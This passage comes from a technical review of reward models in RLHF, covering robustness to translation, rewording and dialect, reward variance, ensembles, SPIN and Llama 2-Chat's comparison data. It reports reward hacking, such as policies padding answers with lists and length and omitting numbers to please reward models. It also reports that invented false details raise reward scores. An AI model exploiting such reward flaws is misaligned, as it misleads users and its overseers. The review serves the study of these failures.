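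Gureja and colleagues checked whether the English labels survived translation. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish initially agreed with the labels on 80% to 87% of a sample, and on 94% to 98% after the researchers filtered and revised the items. The later figures are not fully independent, because the researchers discussed disagreements with the annotators and updated labels during the revision. When the researchers used a weaker translation system, reward model accuracy was one to three points lower, so part of the gap between English and other languages probably comes from the translations.

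Results for language models suggest that this part can be large. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) studied how translation errors and evaluation details distort multilingual results, using a test that leading models of the time solved almost perfectly in English. In French, which has abundant training data, GPT-5's score fell by 17.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 15.2%. These drops were sometimes larger than those in Swahili or Telugu. The models tended to do badly in the same languages, as one would expect if the test items were faulty.

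The evidence that rarity causes the gap between languages is correlational. Reward models scored higher in languages with more data, but Gureja and colleagues used a general classification of how much data exists for each language and did not count the comparisons in each reward model's training set. Translation systems also tend to be worse in languages with little data, which would produce the same pattern. The benchmark also hardly tests rare languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which extends the design to models that judge answers about images, added Bengali and Kazakh because none of the original 23 languages counts as low-resource.

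A reward model can also score one language higher than another while correctly ranking responses within each language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares the scores that automatic evaluators, including four reward models, give to the same content in 23 languages, and reports a bias towards languages with less data. An accuracy test misses this bias because both responses in a pair are in the same language.

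### The same meaning in other words

Rewording an English text avoids the problems of translating it. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect how the two responses rank, and tests ten of the models that score highest on RewardBench. Seven are reward models of 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three are language models that name the better response.

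Adding quotation marks around the text, or spaces around the punctuation, changed accuracy by only a few points. Keyboard typos in 30% of the words lowered accuracy by eight points or less for nine of the ten models. But when Llama-3-70B paraphrased the prompts and responses, most of the models lost between 8 and 16 points. Replacing letters with characters that look the same, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e", lowered most models' accuracy to between 51% and 63%.

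The largest drops came from changes designed to mislead. On Python problems, the researchers added the comment "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one, and accuracy fell below 50% for eight of the ten reward models. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong solution puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, though another's did not fall.

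These failures don't all have the same cause. Typos are common on the web and look-alike characters are rare, so rarity could explain the difference between those two results, although look-alike characters may also damage the text more. Paraphrases are ordinary English, so rarity doesn't explain their effect well. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models have overfitted to features, such as wording and style, that happened to go with preferred responses. Some of the drop may also be an artifact. A paraphrase can correct a mistake in the rejected response. Paraphrasing also gives both responses the same author, which can itself change reward model scores.

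Two of the changes come close to testing the effect of rarity. The researchers encoded the prompts with Rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places and appears often in web text, and with Rot-2, which shifts each letter two places and is much less common. The average drop across the ten models was about 22 points for Rot-13 and 26 for Rot-2, and no model did better on Rot-2. However, the explanation given with the Rot-2 prompts, as printed in the paper's appendix, wrongly describes a shift of 13 places, which could account for the difference. Even without that error, the comparison would concern rarity in pretraining text, not in preference comparisons. With the prompts in Rot-2, nine of the ten models still picked the better response 59% to 80% of the time. Like the small model in the translation study, they can apparently rank many pairs with little help from the prompt.

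Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. They used a dataset in which each response $y$ has a human rating $s$, generated a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of each response with Llama-3-70B, and minimized

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term fits the ratings. The second, weighted by $\alpha = 10$, penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat, average accuracy on the changed items rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, while accuracy on the unchanged ones fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. The gap between the two shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The benefit extended to kinds of changes that were not in the training data, so the reward model did not need examples of every kind of unusual input.

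For comparison, they also added the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the same ratings as the originals. If reward models failed on paraphrases only because they had seen too few, this should have fixed the problem. It reduced the drop on paraphrased safety items from 11.8 to 2.4 points, but the drop on a category of difficult chat items stayed at nearly 7 points.

The more robust reward model also chose better responses. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from the SFT model, Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the robust model's choice in up to 59% of cases. Llama-3-70B had also written the paraphrases used to train the robust reward model, so a human comparison would be more convincing.

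### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They removed the coding items from RewardBench and used two sets of rules to convert the remaining 1,843 items from mainstream American English to AAL. One set changes grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. All 17 models were less accurate on the converted items, by an average of four points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asks for the PIN of a partner's phone. A reward model preferred a refusal in the original version but preferred the reply "1234" in the converted version.

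The researchers also compared the scores that each model gave to the two versions of the same response. On the converted text, all 17 models scored mainstream English much higher, even when the prompt was in AAL. Training a policy on these scores would therefore make it less likely to answer AAL users in their own dialect. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. These pairs are an imperfect check because they had no prompts and don't resemble a chatbot's answers. But the contrast suggests that part of the effect on converted text comes from unnatural spellings, such as "uploat" for "upload". AAL-speaking students had rated the output of the spelling rules at about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

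Of these studies, this one did the most to measure rarity. Mire and colleagues found public training data for 13 of the models and scored samples with a dialect classifier. Each model's data had an average AAL score between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for AAL text written by people. All 13 models therefore had little AAL in their training data, but the range of scores is too narrow to test whether models trained on more AAL do better. Mire and colleagues call underrepresentation a plausible but partial explanation. Annotator prejudice is another possibility, since earlier research found that people who don't speak AAL often perceive it as offensive.

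### Searching for biases automatically

The tests so far depend on researchers guessing which changes will cause trouble. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models do the guessing. Their target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the successor to RewardBench at the time. A language model examined sampled responses with their scores and proposed features that might raise the score. Another model rewrote responses to add each feature $A$ while changing as little else as possible. The researchers then measured the average change in score:

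$$\text{bias}(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y_{\text{with }A})-r_\phi(x,y_{\text{without }A})\big]$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the same pairs in place of a human judge. The search kept features that raised the reward model's score but that Claude judged to be worse, generated variations on them, and repeated the process. Across 20 topics it produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them showed the same disagreement on new prompts with three different rewriting models.

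One discovery was that putting three spaces between words in answers to political questions raised the score, by an average of 0.41 points during the search. Claude preferred the spaced version only 3% of the time. The researchers also tested the effect of inventing specific false details about events that never happened, a feature suggested by one of the candidates. The invented details raised the score by 2.52 points, which implies a 93% chance that a judge would prefer them. Claude preferred them 16% of the time.

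A policy is more likely to learn such a bias if it already writes that kind of text often. Eleven of the 17 candidate features appeared in 6% or less of the sampled responses, and triple spacing appeared in none. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier example, a lead of 0.41 points multiplies a response's probability by about 60. A policy that used triple spacing in one in a million responses before training would use it in only about 60 in a million afterward. Language models invent details far more often than that, so the second bias is more likely to affect training.

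The search works less well for rare features. In a test with planted biases, the first step worked best when a feature appeared in some responses but not in many others. The search found triple spacing only because one sampled response contained a typo, and later rounds turned typos into repeated words and then into extra spaces. Wang and colleagues did not examine the comparisons used to train the Skywork model. Its preference for triple spacing may come from a lack of such text in the training data, or from some feature of preferred responses that extra spaces resemble.

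## Reward models and the author of the response

A developer choosing a reward model wants to know how accurately it will score one particular policy's responses. Benchmarks use responses from many authors, most of them other models, so a reward model that ranks benchmark responses accurately may still rank the policy's responses badly. Even a reward model that ranks the policy's responses accurately may train the policy poorly.

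### Benchmark scores, best-of-N and PPO

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness. The benchmark, a successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

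The researchers first compared benchmark scores with best-of-N results. Tülu 3 8B SFT, the supervised fine-tuned model from the Tülu 3 recipe, generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. This figure applies to a fairly weak policy. When the researchers generated responses with stronger models, so many of the 16 were correct that the choice between them mattered little.

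They then trained the same Tülu model with PPO 17 times, using a different reward model each time. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on Tülu's comparisons scored 60.3. The table groups the 17 runs. Its last two columns average different sets of tests, so only differences within a column are meaningful.

| Reward model built on | Comparisons used | Runs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
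|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B | Tülu's, or Tülu's and Skywork's | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tülu 8B | Skywork's only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu's, or Tülu's and Skywork's | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tülu 8B, deliberately bad | Tülu's, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

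The reward models in the top row differ by up to 19 points in benchmark score, but the policies trained with them performed almost equally well. The best policy overall came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. Two of the nine reward models have the same listed settings, but their policies ended 0.8 points apart, so most of the variation in that row could be chance.

The Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. One of them was trained on the same comparisons as two of the Tülu-based models, with the same learning rate and number of passes. It scored 69.4 on the benchmark, about ten points more than those two, and its best-of-16 results were slightly better. But the policy trained with it scored 56.4, while the policies trained with the other two scored 59.5 and 60.3.

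Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's model family, instead of downloading the finished reward model. This complicates the search for a better starting model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, built reward models on 40 chat models and found that replacing the usual Llama model with the best one of similar size raised benchmark performance by 3% to 14%. The study measured accuracy but trained no policies, so a developer who followed its ranking could end up with the kind of mismatch between reward model and policy that failed in PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after reinforcement learning.

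### Why good rankers trained the policy badly

The two reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons may simply have been inaccurate. PPO used prompts from Tülu's dataset, which these models had not been trained on, and they were relatively poor at picking among the Tülu model's responses.

That explanation doesn't fit the Llama-based reward models, which were the best in the table at choosing among responses from the same model. They might have ranked responses worse on the PPO prompts than on the test prompts, but their training data included Tülu's comparisons. Something else probably went wrong once PPO began.

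One possible explanation for the low scores is that the policy drifts during PPO. Choosing the best of N responses produces a KL divergence from the original policy of at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for N = 16. PPO can move a policy much further, to responses that a reward model has never ranked. A Llama-based reward model could then be accurate at the start of training and inaccurate later. But Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so if a policy had improved and then deteriorated, the table would show its peak. So drift could explain the low scores only if it began to harm the policy early in training.

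The other candidate is that the reward model gave nearly equal scores to everything the policy was likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of these scores the reward variance:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

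Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the size of the gaps between them.

Suppose the policy writes answers A and B half the time each, and A is better. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank A above B, so best-of-N would choose A with either. In the simplest model of policy training, each response has its own adjustable number, and each update changes that number in proportion to the response's probability times its score minus the average score. For A, this product is 0.25 with the wide gap and 0.0025 with the narrow one, so training is a hundred times slower at the start with the narrow gap.

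Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example, but it would not help if the reward model already gave widely different scores to text the policy never writes, because those gaps would grow too. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances.

The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is.

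The same reward model can give scores with high variance to one policy's responses and low variance to another's. The proof uses two excellent responses to a prompt and two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different one of these responses and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never writes the response that one reward model scores highly gets practically the same score for everything it writes, so it learns almost nothing from that model, but the other reward model could train it quickly.

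To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on a fifth of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from other models. They used the remaining prompts to train five reward models, each on data with a different share of on-policy comparisons. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, labeled all the pairs and served as the true reward, so the experiment involved no human judges.

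| Share of on-policy comparisons | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who saw only the last column would choose the reward model with no on-policy comparisons, which is the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Such reward models trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. Mixing on-policy and off-policy comparisons avoided most of the trade-off. The reward model with 75% on-policy comparisons was ten points more accurate on other models' text than the one with 100%, and only slightly less accurate on the policy's responses.

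Razin and colleagues also made a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of only 0.111 by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. This model improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Even ArmoRM, which defines the true reward, was slower than one of the proxies for the first couple of passes through the prompts. With longer training, the gains from the proxies leveled off sooner and could reverse.

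Across the reward models in this experiment, the increase in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' text. An average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general. A second experiment, with four public reward models, showed that high variance alone is not enough. The model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

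Low variance would fit the results of Malik and colleagues. It would leave best-of-16 unaffected but slow PPO down, and the policies trained with Llama-based reward models did end only 0.4 to 2.3 points above their starting score. Distinguishing low variance from drift would require knowing how far those policies moved. They would have stayed close to the starting point if the cause was low variance, whereas drift would have carried them away from it while their reward kept rising.

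### Equal on test data, different on policy outputs

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) measured how drift affects reward models that perform about equally well on a test set. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial parameters and the sample of text they saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. Two of the tasks used human comparisons, one of the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues and the other of responses from a chat assistant.

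The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points on these two tasks. But they diverged on the responses they would have to score in use. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. The response one reward model picked also got lower scores from the others, and the gap was larger when they came from a different pretraining run. Larger reward models showed the same gap.

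During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the researchers sampled summaries every 2,000 steps and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining seeds. This is direct evidence that a policy, as it drifts, produces responses whose scores are no longer determined by the comparisons.

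However, the pretraining seed cannot explain why the Llama-based reward models failed in PPO, because Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same pretrained Llama network and differ only in post-training. If the two findings have a common cause, it must be more general, such as differences in how each network represents text that the comparisons do not cover.

Because reward models disagree with each other, combining several of them may help. Eisenstein and colleagues made the scores of different models comparable by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. On Reddit summaries, a single 3B reward model selected responses that beat the SFT model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Combining five reward models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and combining five from separate pretraining runs raised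 it to 90%.

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and may have shared their errors. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, also favored the ensembles, but its ratings showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's did.

Ensembles did not help where all the members made the same mistake. In the chat comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and included longer passages copied from the post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

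Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses in their data, but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this point. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the optimum for the average reward. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the biased optimum.

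### Overrated models

If a reward model scores some authors' responses too high, the error should be visible when it compares whole models. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this error by comparing reward scores with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings. Five reward models scored many models' responses to 805 questions, and on average the models with higher Elo ratings also had higher reward scores.

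Reward models did overrate some models. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model that researchers had trained further with a method similar to DPO, sometimes received higher scores than much stronger models. The overrated models had all been trained on preferences, which Zhu and colleagues see as a possible source of the bias. That training could plausibly have taught the models features that reward models overvalue.

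Their correction starts from the win rate that the votes imply. If the overrated model has rating $E_O$ and a reference model has rating $E_R$, the expected win rate is

$$P_O=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_R-E_O)/400}}$$

Both models answer the same $N$ prompts, and the reward model gives their answers to prompt $i$ the scores $s_i^O$ and $s_i^R$. The method looks for the offset $\Delta$ that brings the reward model's average prediction as close as possible to the expected win rate:

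$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^O+\Delta-s_i^R\big)\approx P_O$$

For an overrated model, $\Delta$ is negative. Zhu and colleagues added it to that model's scores, marked whichever response then scored higher as preferred, and trained the reward model further on the resulting pairs. They used 20,000 prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the reference.

The original bias is the difference between the predicted and expected win rates, divided by $P_O$ or $1-P_O$, whichever is larger. It was 0.64 for one of the Skywork reward models. If the votes implied an even match, a reward model with that bias would predict an 82% win rate for the overrated model.

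After the correction, this reward model's accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. The average gain across the five reward models on the whole benchmark was only 0.74 points, or about 0.64 compared with further training on uncorrected pairs. A reward model that had shown little bias at the start did not improve. The researchers also used the corrected Skywork model to choose training pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose score on an instruction-following test rose by 2.4 points.

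The method treats every response from one model as equally overrated, which cannot be quite right, and it reproduces any biases of the people who vote. An offset that applied equally to all of a policy's responses would do no harm when the policy trains on its own text, because it would cancel out in every comparison. The offset matters when a developer compares responses from several models, for instance to select training data. The features that cause it can still do harm in reinforcement learning if the policy can produce more of them. Formatting is plausibly one such feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text and division into many paragraphs as common features of language models' writing that can also raise reward scores.

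Malik and colleagues found another effect of authorship when they had reward models rank responses from eight models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tülu, Llama or Qwen each ranked responses from their own family higher than the other reward models did. The effect was small, but it remained when they compared reward models with the same training data. In the PPO runs, such a preference might have pulled the Tülu policy towards Llama's style, though nobody has tested this.

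### Human-written responses as unusual inputs

Nearly half of Stiennon and colleagues' summary pairs included one written by a person. Many later datasets contain far less human writing. In the Tülu mixture that Malik and colleagues used, models wrote both responses in all 270,000 pairs, and GPT-4o judged them. For a reward model trained on such data, a human-written response may be out of distribution.

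There is little direct evidence about how reward models treat human writing. A clean test would check whether a reward model gives equal scores to human and model responses that careful judges consider equally good. The closest result concerns automatic measures of translation and summary quality, which are not reward models. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) reports that two such measures scored model outputs above human references. For German to English, one measure scored only one translation system below the human translations. The paper attributes this to models trained on the same data making similar mistakes and producing text with similar features, which human writing lacks. Another measure, trained on human ratings that included ratings of human translations, was better at distinguishing human translations from model outputs, as one would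 expect if coverage matters.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on human writing alone. They collected short stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts, paired stories written for the same prompt, and counted the one with more votes as better. To reduce noise, they kept only pairs with a clear difference in votes where the winner had appeared later, since an older story has had more time to collect votes. They also removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 more recent ones for testing.

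The best general-purpose language model in the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and small open models agreed 56% to 60% of the time. Reward models trained on the stories reached 78% with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Careful filtering of the training data mattered more than quantity, since small reward models trained on 395,000 or more loosely filtered pairs leveled off at 65% to 70%.

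Human authorship may have little to do with the five-point advantage. The trained reward models had learned what this forum's readers vote for, while Claude had only general instructions. The comparison also involves prompted judges, so it does not show how an ordinary reward model trained on model responses would score the stories.

Fein and colleagues also tested reward models trained on human stories on model-written text. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst. People preferred its top choice to its bottom choice only 56.4% of the time. On five other writing benchmarks, which consist largely of text from language models, its accuracy was 47%, 48%, 50%, 54% and 67%, with four of the five close to chance. This would be expected if a reward model works best on the kind of author it trained on, but the task also differs, since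 these benchmarks compare edited versions of drafts instead of whole stories by different people.

### When the demonstration always wins

A developer could try to make human writing less rare by pairing each demonstration with a response from the policy and always marking the demonstration as preferred. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built a training method called SPIN on such pairs. In round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to each prompt $x$ that has a demonstration $y$. The next policy minimizes

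$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ limits how far the policy moves in one round. This is the loss that DPO uses, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, but no judge has compared the responses. The new policy then writes the responses for the next round.

As in DPO, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's acts as a score. Chen and colleagues derive the policy that minimizes this loss, and their result implies that the score is

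$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations and the constant depends only on the prompt. The right-hand side measures how much more likely the demonstrator is than the policy to write $y$. It contains nothing about quality, so the score identifies the author.

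Suppose demonstrators answer a question correctly 70% of the time and otherwise make a common mistake, while the policy answers correctly 90% of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake. Up to a constant, the mistake scores $\log(0.3/0.1)$, or about 1.1, and the correct answer scores $\log(0.7/0.9)$, or about −0.25. With $\lambda=1$, the next policy makes the mistake 30% of the time. A reward model trained on the same pairs would learn the same ranking, since its loss has the same form.

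Chen and colleagues tested the method on a 7B model that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat200k, using 50,000 prompts from that dataset. The model's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over several rounds, while further SFT on the same data added less than one point. The first round alone did about as well as DPO with 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

Although the paper describes the demonstrations as human, OpenAI models generated the UltraChat dialogues. These models were much stronger than the 7B policy, so the demonstration was usually also the better response. In one example, the policy's answer included made-up percentages for how commuters travel in Southampton, while the demonstration was a general answer with a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round, the policy's answer no longer contained made-up figures.

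Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training stops only when the policy writes exactly as the demonstrators do, and they acknowledge that this limits how good the policy can become. Once a policy writes better than its demonstrators, always preferring the demonstration makes it worse. Some developers have replaced human demonstrations with model responses because their models had reached this point. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers could choose either the poster's summary or the model's, so their comparisons contained information about quality that SPIN's pairs lack.

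## Llama 2-Chat: new comparisons for each new version of the policy

In 2023, Meta's researchers decided that their chat model had largely caught up with the people who wrote its demonstrations, and they moved annotation effort to comparisons. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes this decision and the training that followed, which produced Llama 2-Chat, a set of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models are long out of date, but the paper gives figures for both the demonstrations and the comparisons, including the size of every weekly batch of comparisons.

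### Demonstrations from paid writers

The researchers began SFT with public instruction datasets, but found much of the data too uniform and too low in quality for training a chat model. They set aside millions of these examples and hired annotators through vendors to write both prompts and answers, stopping at 27,540 demonstrations. They report that the smaller dataset gave notably better results and that demonstrations from different vendors produced markedly different models, but they give no figures for either observation.

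The Llama 2 team then compared 180 human-written answers with answers sampled from the SFT model. To their surprise, the sampled answers were often as good, so they concluded that annotators could spend more of their time comparing responses.

The check suggests that more demonstrations from the same writers would have added little. It does not show that the demonstrations were bad, since a model that successfully imitated good demonstrations would also write answers of roughly equal quality. Touvron and colleagues do not report how many samples matched the human answers.

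*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* argues that comparisons might work better than imitating written responses because people differ less when judging answers than when writing them. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a policy that imitates them all learns to write the worst answers along with the best. Because judgments are more consistent, a reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores.

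Suppose one demonstration in 20 is poor and the policy imitates its demonstrators exactly, so one in 20 of its answers is poor too. If a reward model always scores poor answers lower than good ones, and developers train the policy on the higher-scoring of two samples, only one training example in 400 will be poor. Annotators who compare hundreds of thousands of samples also see many poor answers, so the reward model does not have to extrapolate to recognize them.

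Touvron and colleagues offer little evidence for this argument. They plot the scores of responses from successive versions of the policy, and the low-scoring responses gradually disappear. But training selected for high scores, so the plot could look the same even if the reward model were wrong. They also say that judges "arguably" vary less than writers, but they measured agreement only among judges. When three annotators compared answers from Llama 2-Chat with those from other chatbots, their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was lower when the two models were about equally good.

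Meta's researchers also argue that a policy trained by imitation cannot outperform its most skilled demonstrators, whereas people can recognize a better answer than they could write. The Reddit experiment supports this second argument. Neither that experiment nor Meta's account separates the effects of noise from those of off-policy text.

### Fourteen batches and five versions

To produce a comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose the better of two responses. The responses came from two variants of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness to make the responses more varied. The annotator also rated the difference on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The researchers collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, and trained a reward model for each. The first weekly batch had 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth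 had 249,356. The total was 1,418,091, or about fifty for every demonstration.

As the policy improved, its responses changed. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it never trains on the new kind of response, so before each new round of training they collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions of the policy. They also kept public comparisons, including the Reddit summaries, in the reward models' training data. They saw no harm from the public data and thought it might make the reward models harder to exploit.

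The team trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until RLHF-V4, they used only rejection sampling. They fine-tuned the 70B model on the best of N answers it had generated to each prompt, treating those answers as demonstrations. After that, they added PPO on top of rejection sampling. The smaller models were trained on the 70B model's selected answers, which were off-policy for them. Each version started from the base model rather than the previous version.

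The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. The researchers had trained it only on samples from the second version. For later versions they added the best samples from all earlier ones, and they report that this solved the problem, again without figures.

To check for overoptimization, Touvron and colleagues scored the policy with a second reward model trained on public comparisons. The two reward models' scores did not diverge, which they suggest may be due to the regular updates. They did not train a policy without updates to test this. The second reward model may also have been a weak check, since another reward model trained on public data performed barely above chance on Llama 2-Chat's responses.

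The final results varied with the judge. GPT-4 put the last version ahead of ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. On a different set of prompts, human annotators preferred the 70B model in 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, called 31.5% ties, and preferred ChatGPT in the remaining 32.5%.

### Harder pairs or unfamiliar responses

Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test their reward models. The table shows how often each judge picked the response people preferred. The OpenAssistant model is similar to the one LeVine and colleagues tested on translated summaries.

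| Judge | Reddit summaries | Meta's helpfulness test | Meta's safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant reward model | 71.7% | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4, prompted to choose | not tested | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 75.5% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Meta's safety reward model | 71.7% | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The OpenAssistant model's accuracy was almost 18 points lower on Meta's helpfulness test than on the summaries. Unfamiliar responses are one possible reason, but Meta's test pairs were also harder. Meta's own helpfulness model had trained on both kinds of comparison, and its accuracy still fell by about 12 points. If that drop reflects the harder pairs, they could account for about two thirds of the OpenAssistant model's drop.

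The pairs were hard because the two responses were often close in quality, according to the annotators' ratings. Meta's helpfulness model chose the same response as the annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the pairs where the difference was negligible or unclear. Moving a fifth of the test pairs from the first group to the second would lower the model's accuracy by about five points, even if the model stayed the same. Near-ties made up a growing share of each batch as the policy improved, because both responses were often good. The researchers also asked annotators to write harder prompts over time.

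Unfamiliar responses may not be the only cause of the remaining gap. Meta's reward models were much larger, and GPT-4's results suggest that general ability helps even without training on these comparisons. The annotators' instructions also matter, because familiarity with a policy's responses is of limited use if the reward model has learned a different standard for judging them. Meta's safety model, for example, was trained mostly on safety comparisons, many of them between Llama 2-Chat's own responses, but it reached only 56.2% on the helpfulness test.

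The researchers also used the four-step ratings in training, by adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

In one variant, $m$ is 1 for a significantly better response and falls in steps to 0 for a near-tie. When the two scores are equal, a pair with a margin of 1 contributes 1.31 to the loss, compared with 0.69 without a margin, so training pushes the scores further apart. Average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 63.0%. The margin also made scores more extreme, and Touvron and colleagues note that PPO can be sensitive to such changes.

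### Testing old reward models on new comparisons

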